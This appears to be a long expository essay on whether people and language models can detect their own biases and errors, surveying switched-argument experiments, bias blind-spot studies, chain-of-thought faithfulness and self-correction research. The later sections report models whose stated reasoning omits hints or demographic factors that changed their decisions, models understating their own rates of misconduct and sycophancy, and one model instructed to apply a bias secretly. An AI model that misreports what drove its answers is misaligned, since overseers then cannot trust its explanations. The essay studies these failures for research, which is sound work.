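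People rarely gave up a hunch while writing reasons for it, and they gave up right ones about as often as wrong ones. Of the 40 people whose hunch was wrong, 8 abandoned it, and only 2 of those moved to the right answer. Minutes later, when they saw their own argument presented as a stranger's, they were much more willing to reject it and somewhat able to tell good arguments from bad ones. By a rough calculation, the improvement in $d'$ is only just distinguishable from chance in a sample this small, but the second experiment reproduced the figure from the first almost exactly.

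Some of the gap between 66 and 41 per cent could reflect a difference in skill between two groups, rather than each person's ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones. Each participant judged only one switched argument, so the right and wrong arguments came from different people. Those who had solved the problem correctly may well be better at syllogisms, and would tend to find the correct solution convincing again whoever it was attributed to.

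### The half who noticed

When Trouche and colleagues described the trick, 53 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 46 per cent in the second said they had noticed it. Many of them probably hadn't, since only 32 per cent of these participants in the first experiment and 40 per cent in the second could say which problem it involved. As a precaution, the researchers excluded everyone who said they had noticed from the main analysis, which makes it likely that the remaining participants mistook their own argument for someone else's.

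People who had been right were more likely to be excluded. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of them said they noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who had been wrong. In the second, the figures were 61 and 30 per cent. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggested that some of those who remained had put little thought into the puzzles or their answers.

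People who missed the switch still rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones. Inattention doesn't explain this well, though it might explain why they missed the switch and why they had written poor arguments in the first place. On most of the ordinary problems, too, both those who noticed the switch and those who didn't were more critical of arguments for wrong answers, so this ability isn't limited to careless participants.

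Excluding people who noticed the switch is a bigger problem for the before-and-after comparison. If people who were right are more likely to notice, those who remain include unusually many who had just made a mistake they wouldn't usually make, and some of them would correct it on any second attempt. The second experiment shows some sign of this. Among the people who later missed the switch, accuracy on that problem fell from 53 per cent to 43 per cent while they wrote their arguments, compared with a fall from 63 to 57 among all participants. Part of the later rise to 64 per cent may be a return to their usual accuracy.

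### Authorship and disagreement

Carla read on her screen that the argument was a stranger's and that she herself had given a different answer. Either claim could have made her examine the argument more closely. The screen also showed her the right answer, which she may never have considered. She could have compared the two answers and kept the one that looked better without finding anything wrong with her sentence about the loaves. In research on models, this would be close to external feedback, although nothing on the screen marked the answer as correct. The extra round in the second experiment doesn't help separate these explanations, because people in that round saw only their own answer.

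Trouche and colleagues explain their results mainly by disagreement. They claim that people barely check an argument if they accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and check it properly if they reject the conclusion. People always accept the conclusions of their own arguments, at least while writing them, so they don't scrutinize those arguments. On this view the laziness can even be useful, because in a conversation it saves effort to open with a weak argument and improve it if the other person objects. The researchers deliberately combined authorship with disagreement, since the two go together whenever people argue. That suits their purpose, but it means the experiments can't show whether attributing an argument to a stranger is enough by itself to improve criticism.

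They compare their results to belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. In 1983, Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 92 per cent of syllogisms with believable conclusions, whether or not the syllogisms were valid. When the conclusions were unbelievable, people accepted 46 per cent of the valid syllogisms and 8 per cent of the invalid ones. People seem to reason better when they disbelieve the conclusion.

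However, when Trippas and colleagues combined their 22 studies, believability did not generally change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. It mostly changed how willing they were to accept an argument, though the pattern varied with the reasoner's ability. Disbelieving a claim about cigarettes is different from having just given a different answer, so this result doesn't refute the selective laziness account, but it does remove much of the support that belief bias gave the account.

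People also favour answers labelled as their own when there is no argument to assess. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another participant's estimates. On one question in the first experiment, which had 99 participants, the screen showed an arbitrary number as the person's own earlier estimate and their real estimate as the other participant's. Across four experiments of this type, people who missed the switch leaned towards the number they believed was theirs. This preference probably accounts for some of the 56 per cent who rejected their own arguments. It would apply to right and wrong arguments alike, so it doesn't explain why people rejected the wrong ones more often.

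The same paper describes an experiment by Harvey and Harries that varied the true author and the stated author separately. People combined four forecasts, one of which was either their own earlier forecast or someone else's, and could be labeled as either. They gave that forecast less weight only when it was someone else's and was labeled that way, so their own forecast kept its full weight even when it was labeled as someone else's. Nobody had told them that they had previously forecast something different, so people may turn against their own views only when a rival view is labeled as theirs. This is one experiment on forecasts, and people may treat arguments differently.

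A cleaner test of selective laziness would add a condition in which the experimenters truthfully tell Carla that she answered "none", but present her own argument as that of a stranger who agreed with her. Comparing her verdict with the one she gives when the argument is labelled as hers would isolate the effect of authorship, and comparing it with her verdict on the switched screen would isolate the effect of disagreement.

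She should also judge whether the argument is sound instead of choosing between two answers, so that she can't do well just by recognising the right answer when she sees it. And she should judge several good and several bad arguments, so that the researchers can calculate a $d'$ for her alone. The practical obstacle is that people recognise their own words. About half of the participants reported noticing after a few minutes, and those who agreed with the "stranger" would have an extra reason to be suspicious. A longer delay would help. (The equivalent tests on language models, which later sections describe, are easier to set up because the experimenter only has to change a label.)

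### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) changed the apparent author of participants' judgments without inventing a disagreement. They also studied biases, whereas the syllogism experiments had mostly tested isolated errors.

Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first of nine experiments, which together had more than 6,000 participants. People rated how likely they would be to rent fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively African American or distinctively white. They then read about research on how a host's race can bias such ratings, looked at a set of ratings, and judged from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings. Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled either as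 their own, as an algorithm's or as another person's. Others saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

People saw more bias in ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, even when the ratings were in fact their own, so the label alone can change how much bias people report. The result also held for gender, age and attractiveness, and when participants could earn a bonus for judging accurately. Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that they earned it if their judgement matched that of another participant who had seen the same ratings. This rewards agreement between observers more than truth, but participants who went easy on themselves risked losing the bonus.

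Morewedge attributes this to the introspection illusion. People remember not thinking about race when they made their own ratings, but they can judge an algorithm only by its results. Consistent with this, the people most prone to the bias blind spot showed the largest difference between the bias they saw in the algorithm and the bias they saw in themselves. Motives probably matter too, since finding prejudice in a machine is less uncomfortable than finding it in oneself.

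People can see more bias without seeing it more accurately. Participants saw no more influence of the star ratings, a good reason to prefer a listing, in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, which counts against a general increase in suspicion. But a higher average can't show whether participants whose ratings favoured white hosts saw more bias than those whose ratings didn't, as they would if they could tell when bias was present.

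In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to correct ratings labelled as an algorithm's than ratings labelled as their own, and the algorithm-labelled ratings ended up less biased. This is a better outcome than a change in opinion because participants' decisions improved. However, if ratings favour white hosts on average, people can reduce the average bias by adjusting their ratings the other way, even if they can't tell whether their own ratings needed it.

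The participants also had two kinds of help that people checking their own work usually lack. The researchers had told them which bias to look for, and they could look at a set of ratings together. A set can reveal a pattern that a single rating can't, such as consistently lower ratings for hosts with one kind of name.

### Self-distancing

People can also step back from their own point of view without being deceived about who wrote what. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) studied how people reason about their own troubles and other people's. The title refers to King Solomon, who gave others wise advice but, by their account, managed his own life badly.

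In their first study, 104 students in relationships imagined that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then answered questions meant to measure wise reasoning, such as how important it was to have more information, how much they had considered the other people's perspectives, and how many ways the situation might turn out. Those who thought about a friend scored more than a standard deviation higher than those who thought about themselves.

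The second study, with 120 students, varied whose problem it was and how people thought about it. Some used "I" and "me", while others used the third person and a name, so that Carla would ask herself why Carla was feeling this way. Students who considered their own problem in the third person scored about as well as those who considered a friend's. A third study repeated this with 469 adults and a story about betrayal by a friend or relative. Self-distancing helped again, but a small gap remained, close to statistical significance ($p = 0.071$). People aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as people aged 20 to 40.

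The claim in the paper's subtitle that self-distancing "eliminates" the difference is too strong. Grossmann and Kross combined the last two studies and estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That interval includes gaps as large as the original one. The evidence does support the weaker claim that self-distancing narrows the gap, at least for imagined situations.

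It is less clear whether self-distancing would help people find mistakes. The questions had no right answers, and several asked people to report on their own thinking, so people could score well by saying they had considered everyone's point of view. The question closest to self-criticism asked how certain people were of the answers they had given. In the third study, this certainty had almost no relation to their other answers, so those who scored as wiser were generally no less sure they were right. The researchers dropped the question from the score.

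## What language models can say about their own biases

Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard psychologist who helped create a widely used test of implicit bias, once asked a language model what biases it might have. According to Social Science Space, it replied "I am a white male". A month later, the same question produced a long and "correct" answer about how it could be biased. A model could give either answer whether or not it treated job applicants fairly, so such answers mean little until someone compares them with the model's behaviour.

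Researchers have made that comparison for models' general self-ratings, the reasons models give for particular decisions, and the diagnoses they offer after someone tells them the right answer.

### Self-ratings

Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025), in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, brought the human bias blind spot into research on language models. They had models and people rate other people of different social positions. Both gave more negative ratings to people with less education, money and status, but the models did so to a significantly greater degree. This finding covers only ratings of others, so it doesn't show whether a model rates itself as less biased than anyone else.

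Bentley and colleagues also found that people were worse at noticing this bias in AI than in themselves. But in the Airbnb experiments described earlier, people saw more bias in ratings labelled as an algorithm's. Those participants could look at a set of ratings and knew which bias to look for, which may explain the difference.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a closer equivalent of the blind spot surveys, and it also checks the models' answers against their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar used nine published evaluations to measure how often 12 models behaved in particular ways (three of the models count twice, with and without reasoning). The sycophancy evaluation, for instance, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and asked the same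 question about "capable AI agents in general". A model that knows itself should do better on the first question.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions are useless. One version of the task gave the model only a description of the situation, and another gave it the exact test questions.

| Evaluation | Description, asked about itself | Description, asked about AI in general | Exact questions, asked about itself | Exact questions, asked about AI in general |
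|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Average of all nine | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself never helped in these comparisons. The result for demographic bias is especially informative because models differ a lot in this bias, so a model's answers about itself could have carried information that other models' answers lacked. When the models had seen the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. The leading models predicted their own behaviour no better than the small ones did.

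For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models consistently gave lower rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is in the same direction as the human one, but here Blandfort and Pawar knew the true rates, so they could tell which rating was wrong. Self-reports based on a description were 0.19 below the true rates on average, and asking about a generic agent removed most of that shortfall, so the error was mainly in what the models said about themselves.

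This looks like a blind spot, but mostly for misconduct, such as lying under pressure. None of the nine evaluations tests for a reasoning bias such as anchoring. People show a larger blind spot for unflattering biases than for harmless ones, and the same may be true of models.

### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists call a bias explicit when people will state it and implicit when it shows only in their associations or choices. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between members of two groups, GPT-4 chose neither 98 per cent of the time.

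They then gave eight models two less direct tests. In the first, the model matched each word in a list with one of two group labels. One GPT-4 response paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones. In the second, the model made a decision involving two people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Across the eight models, both associations and decisions showed a bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

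The word test is weaker evidence than the decisions because its materials come from famous psychology experiments, and a model may simply reproduce the result it has read about. However, Bai and colleagues deliberately chose a format for the decisions that magnifies small leanings, since each person must get a different workshop.

These tests date from May 2024 or earlier and used models that are now old, but newer work has similar findings. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that, in medical decisions, models subtly gave lower priority to patients of low socioeconomic status when comparing them with others. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found in 2026 that every model it examined produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing.

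A likely reason models pass the older tests is that the questions name the groups outright. *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) gives the example of "a Jewish person and Muslim person" and points out that people usually infer identity from names or habits. A model may have learned to be careful around the labels without losing the associations.

#### Recognising bias when asked

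A model might recognise a biased answer if asked about it directly. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, using questions like the following. An old man and a young man are waiting in a phone shop. Which of them is bad with technology? With no other information, "the old man" is a biased answer. If the text adds that the old man couldn't switch his phone on, the text supports that answer.

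Llama2-7B-Chat was good at flagging biased answers, but it also flagged more than 90 per cent of the unbiased ones, so it was poor at telling the two apart. Prompts meant to reduce bias also made models more evasive. When Yang and colleagues added a short debiasing phrase, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on questions without enough information rose from 36 to 90 per cent, because it usually chose "unknown", but its accuracy on questions that did contain the answer fell from 77 to 17 per cent.

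The models were small or old and judged test items rather than their own decisions. Current models may well be better at telling biased answers from unbiased ones, but the experiment shows why a model's agreement that an answer is biased is weak evidence unless the model has also been tested on unbiased answers.

### The reasons a model gives

A model's explanation of a single decision is easier to check than a person's, because researchers can rerun the model's decision with one detail changed, as *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this check with a four-step method and applied it to decisions on job, loan and university applications.

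1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might influence the decisions, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each factor, the system writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. A judge model discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways. This eliminated 42 per cent of the candidates.
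3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the factor makes no difference, decisions should flip in its favour about as often as against it. A statistically significant imbalance means that the factor shifts decisions.
4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and judges whether it cites the factor as a reason. The researchers call a bias "unverbalized" if the reasoning cites it in at most 30 per cent of these cases.

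In one example, adding a sentence about religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. In one version the model said the applicant's debts were an insurmountable concern, and in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them. It didn't mention religion in either version. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

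Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models. In hiring, five of them favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations without citing race. Across the three tasks, the unmentioned effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minority applicants. The method also found factors that earlier researchers hadn't thought to test. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job with no language requirement, and two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

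These biases mostly run in the opposite direction from those Bai and colleagues found, which tended to disadvantage marginalised groups. The results don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ. But a model that described its biases by repeating what it had read about stereotypes would get the direction wrong here.

#### How much the omissions prove

The 12.4 per cent figure doesn't mean that Claude concealed the influence of religion in the other 87.6 per cent of flipped cases, because some of those flips may have been random. A gain of 3.7 points on 2,500 applications is about 92 extra approvals. Suppose, for illustration, that the sentence about religion turned 150 rejections into approvals and 58 approvals into rejections. The net gain would be 92, but up to 116 of the 208 flips could be the kind of random change that any small edit causes. In those cases the model would have had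 no influence of religion to report. The bias can be detected only in the total, just as anchoring can't be detected from a single Danube estimate.

About a third of the detected effects have confidence intervals that include zero, so the recurring pattern is more reliable than any single result. The method does seem able to find hidden biases. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the method detected 85 per cent of the cases, and it correctly set aside every bias they had told the model to state openly. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, because some of the factors may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

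A model can also mention a factor without admitting its influence, and the method counts a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast appeared to be the most open of the seven models because it mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, however, it described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, that statement would misreport the model's reasoning, and the filter would have hidden the error.

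### Hints that models use without mentioning

Experiments with planted hints are a cleaner test, because the influence is a specific text that a model could easily mention. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the professor's answer, and had a judge model check whether the reasoning described this influence. DeepSeek-R1 described it in 59 per cent of these cases, compared with 7 per cent for its non-reasoning counterpart.

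Reasoning models had a similar advantage with most other hints. This advantage may come from their training. Developers reward many ordinary models for responses that people like, and a response that openly defers to a professor can look worse than one that argues smoothly for the same answer. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o to simulate such a reward system, it preferred the responses that didn't mention the hint.

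When Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a non-reasoning model from the same family on loan decisions, the two had the same number of unmentioned biases. A model can explicitly weigh a professor's opinion, as in "the professor chose B, so perhaps I'm missing something", but an applicant's name gives it no comparable argument to write down. Reasoning models' better reporting of hints therefore may not carry over to biases.

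Other work on hints gives widely varying figures. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that an Anthropic team found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 reasoning models, whose rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent and averaged 70. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rise doesn't show that the model had become more likely to acknowledge hints. Scoring the same answers with a different method raised the overall average to 83 per cent.

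The models often failed to mention hints about their own earlier answers. When Young told a model that it had previously chosen a certain wrong option, and it then chose that option, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 36 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any of the written hints. The other scoring method put the rate at 69 per cent, which was not the lowest. Chua and Evans put an unusual answer under the assistant label and asked the model to reconsider. When that answer influenced the model, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 6 per cent of the time and Gemini's reasoning model never did. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model that changed its answer attributed the change to the question.

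In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55 per cent of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 12 per cent they appeared in neither. A user who sees only the answer therefore misses most of what the model wrote about the hint. But the keywords included common words such as "pattern" and "evaluation", so a match doesn't prove that the model had recognised the hint's influence.

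A model that doesn't mention a hint it used may not always be leaving out a specific step. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many sentences and that these effects add up. There would then be no single sentence where the model used the hint, and a checker might find each step of the reasoning acceptable.

### Explanations after the right answer is known

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied what models say after being shown their mistake. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the texts to the writers, then gave them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices.

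DeepSeek V4 did worst, matching 23 per cent of the texts correctly when guessing would get a third. Its average reported confidence was 88 per cent. It identified the teenager's text in 4 of 42 sessions. Yet its explanations were the most self-critical. The words "stereotype", "stereotyping" or similar appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages Lee read, the model was describing its own reasoning, such as taking enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of youth.

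DeepSeek's more frequent talk of stereotypes looks more like a matter of style than of insight. It also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Inaccuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o was about equally inaccurate and used such words in 2 of 114 explanations, and Grok 4.5, which did no better than guessing, used them in 5 of 113.

A model could correctly diagnose its mistake without self-knowledge, because anyone who can see the texts, the guesses and the true ages can work out that the model probably took formal writing as a sign of maturity. To test whether a model has more insight into its own mistake than an outside observer, researchers could ask a different model to explain the same mistake and compare the two explanations. Lee's study does not include this comparison.

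It is also unclear whether the diagnosis would help DeepSeek judge other texts. Each session started afresh, so it couldn't apply what it had written, and nobody gave it another text to judge in the same conversation. Lee did try warning models in advance that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, but DeepSeek's didn't improve, even though it could name the problem afterwards.

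With only three texts, it is also uncertain whether the errors reflect a bias. Formal writing and age often do go together, as Lee acknowledges, but these texts were exceptions, so a sensible rule of thumb would fail on all of them. Distinguishing a bias from such a rule would require many texts, including formal ones by older writers.

### Evidence for some self-knowledge

Other research suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the model predicted its behaviour significantly better than a second model trained to do the same. If both models learned from the same behavioural data, the first must have had another source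 of information.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared 21 models' statements about sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later experiment in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Their guesses were no more accurate for themselves than for other models. Models seem to have privileged access for some tasks but not others.

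*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports the most relevant positive result for bias. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give certain weights to the attributes of options when choosing between them. For example, a model choosing a flat might give noise much more weight than rent. When the models then reported their weights, the reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50, and training in accurate reporting raised this to 0.74 and 0.75. So a model can, at least sometimes, describe what drives its choices in some detail. But the researchers had just instilled these preferences, and Blandfort and Pawar got much weaker results for tendencies models already had.

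#### Detecting internal states

Another approach alters the model's internal activity directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read a passage in capital letters. They subtracted the activations for an ordinary passage and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. In such experiments, researchers ask the model, "Do you detect an injected thought?" (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time.

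That figure may understate what models can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 84 per cent with the most helpful prompts, and signs of detection inside the model even when its output showed none. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a model may have information about a state it doesn't report.

Detecting a bias is harder than detecting an injected concept for two reasons. An injected concept disturbs the model's normal activity, but a bias is part of that activity, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. The model would also need to report the concept's effect, not just its presence. A model that detected "religion" while assessing a loan would still have to determine whether religion had changed its decision.

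*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in tools that read models' activations. One tool's plain-language descriptions of activations usually included both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but they identified the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the real effects tested. None of the three tools helped an AI investigator predict the effects better than reading the conversation did. The comparison with models' self-reports is only suggestive, because these tools are external.

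#### Predicting what would change an answer

The same study gives an example of biased reasoning. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a line of code that picks a random whole number, with parameters named "max" and "min". For the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually took the names at face value and claimed a range of 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Gemma could evidently work out the range, but the original names led it to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

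Asking Gemma whether parameter names bias it would invite a plausible guess. Karvonen and colleagues instead showed models their own earlier conversations and asked whether a specific edit, such as renaming the parameters, would have changed the answer. They could check each reply by making the edit and rerunning the conversation. An investigator had also thought the edits that made no difference were promising, so a model couldn't do well just by agreeing that it was biased.

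Training on thousands of such questions made models considerably better at answering them, including on new kinds of prompts and on planted hints. This is the best evidence so far that models can learn to report naturally arising influences on their reasoning. The researchers note that this doesn't establish introspection, since a model could learn which features tend to mislead models like itself. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust.

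Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but they also began to behave differently. Their self-descriptions then partly matched how they had behaved before the training.

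## Correcting an answer without outside feedback

A model that can't identify what biased its answer might still be able to correct it. The obvious test is to ask the model to check its answer. If the request doesn't reveal whether the answer was right, any improvement is called intrinsic self-correction.

To correct a wrong answer without outside feedback, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, find the faulty step and fix it. It also has to leave right answers unchanged, which is hard for many models.

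### The early failures

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, review their answers, and answer again with the review in context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | If the correct answer decides when to stop |
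|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row. Some of the drops are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its two-point drop on common sense is four questions. But GPT-3.5's number of right answers on common sense fell by almost half, and Huang and colleagues also found losses with two other models and with several wordings of the request.

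The last column explains why earlier studies reported gains. In those studies, researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the two matched. A review could therefore never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so accuracy could rise but not fall.

Each further try also signals that the model's last answer was wrong. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing among the remaining ones for up to two more tries would fix half of the wrong answers. Guessing would have taken GPT-3.5 from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, not far below the 89.7 per cent it reached with its reviews.

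Other reported gains had different causes. In one writing task, the request for a review described the requirements more fully than the original instructions. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the original instructions, the first attempts scored 81.8 and the reviewed ones 75.1. They also tested a "debate" in which copies of one model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, the debate got 83.0 per cent of maths problems right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent. A review uses extra computation, so to be worthwhile it should do better than other uses of the same amount.

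Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5 kept its maths answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wrong options on the common-sense questions tend to look somewhat relevant, and a request to reconsider may have pushed the model towards one of them.

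### Finding an error and repairing it

A model may fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice the error, can't locate it or can't repair it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and repairing errors separately. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, and marked the first mistake in each. In one chain, the model dropped a word halfway through sorting four words alphabetically.

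People can easily see mistakes like that. Annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked by hand. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9 per cent of the chains.

Even that figure depends partly on how readily a model reports mistakes. GPT-4 scored 39.8 per cent when it judged a whole chain at once and 52.9 per cent when it judged each step separately. But judging steps separately gives a model more chances to report a mistake, and Tyen and colleagues found that models then wrongly reported mistakes in more of the chains that had none. About 85 per cent of the chains led to a wrong answer, so the test favoured models that reported mistakes more readily.

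"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" tested whether PaLM 2 could fix its wrong answers when told where its first mistake was. The model rewrote that step until it came out differently, then continued from there. This fixed between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a randomly chosen step fixed between 5 and 22 per cent, so knowing the location helped. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, however, so "can correct them" in the title is generous. The location is also outside feedback, because it tells the model that it made a mistake as well as where.

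A model's own guess about where its error is proves less useful. Li asked models to name the faulty step in their wrong solutions to word problems, then included that guess in the request for a correction. The number of solutions corrected fell from 45 to 26 out of 168 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 out of 148 for Claude 3 Haiku. It rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 for DeepSeek, although Li writes that the guesses hurt every model. A wrong guess may well be worse than none, because it directs the model to a step that was correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes later models that solve maths problems very well but struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution.

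In 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research and also concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, rather than using it. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general when researchers relied on prompts alone. They did find success under three conditions:

- The task supplies reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program.
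- Developers have trained the model for correction on a large amount of data.
- The task is unusually suitable, for example because the answer splits into parts that the model can check one at a time.

Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give. If the first prompt is poor, a second request may only recover what a better first prompt would have produced, as in the writing task.

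### When a second look pays

Whether a review helps depends on how many right answers it spoils as well as how many wrong ones it fixes. Let $A$ be the model's initial accuracy, $h$ the share of right answers that the review spoils, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-h) + (1-A)c.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, so $A = 0.80$. If it then reviews its answers and changes 5 per cent of the right ones to wrong ones, it loses 40 right answers. If it also corrects 15 per cent of the 200 wrong ones, it gains 30. Accuracy falls to 0.79, even though the model corrected wrong answers at three times the rate it spoiled right ones.

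To break even, the gains must equal the losses:

$$(1-A)c = Ah, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c}{h} = \frac{A}{1-A}.$$

In the example, the model would have to fix 20 per cent of its wrong answers. The required ratio is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at an accuracy of 80 per cent, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. It rises because a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. If a model spoils 5 per cent of its right answers, then above an accuracy of about 95.2 per cent it can't improve its accuracy even if it fixes every error.

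Tyen and colleagues give a real example from a task about keeping track of shuffled objects. With the location of the mistake supplied, PaLM 2 fixed 44 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 7 per cent of its right ones. A model with those rates would go from 50 per cent accuracy to 68.6, but from 99 per cent to 92.8. (The spoiling rate rests on 45 right answers, so it is only a rough estimate.)

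Li proposes that the errors strong models still make are harder to fix. If so, strong models may have a second disadvantage. Li calls DeepSeek's low repair rate the "accuracy-correction paradox", but that rate is based on only 30 errors.

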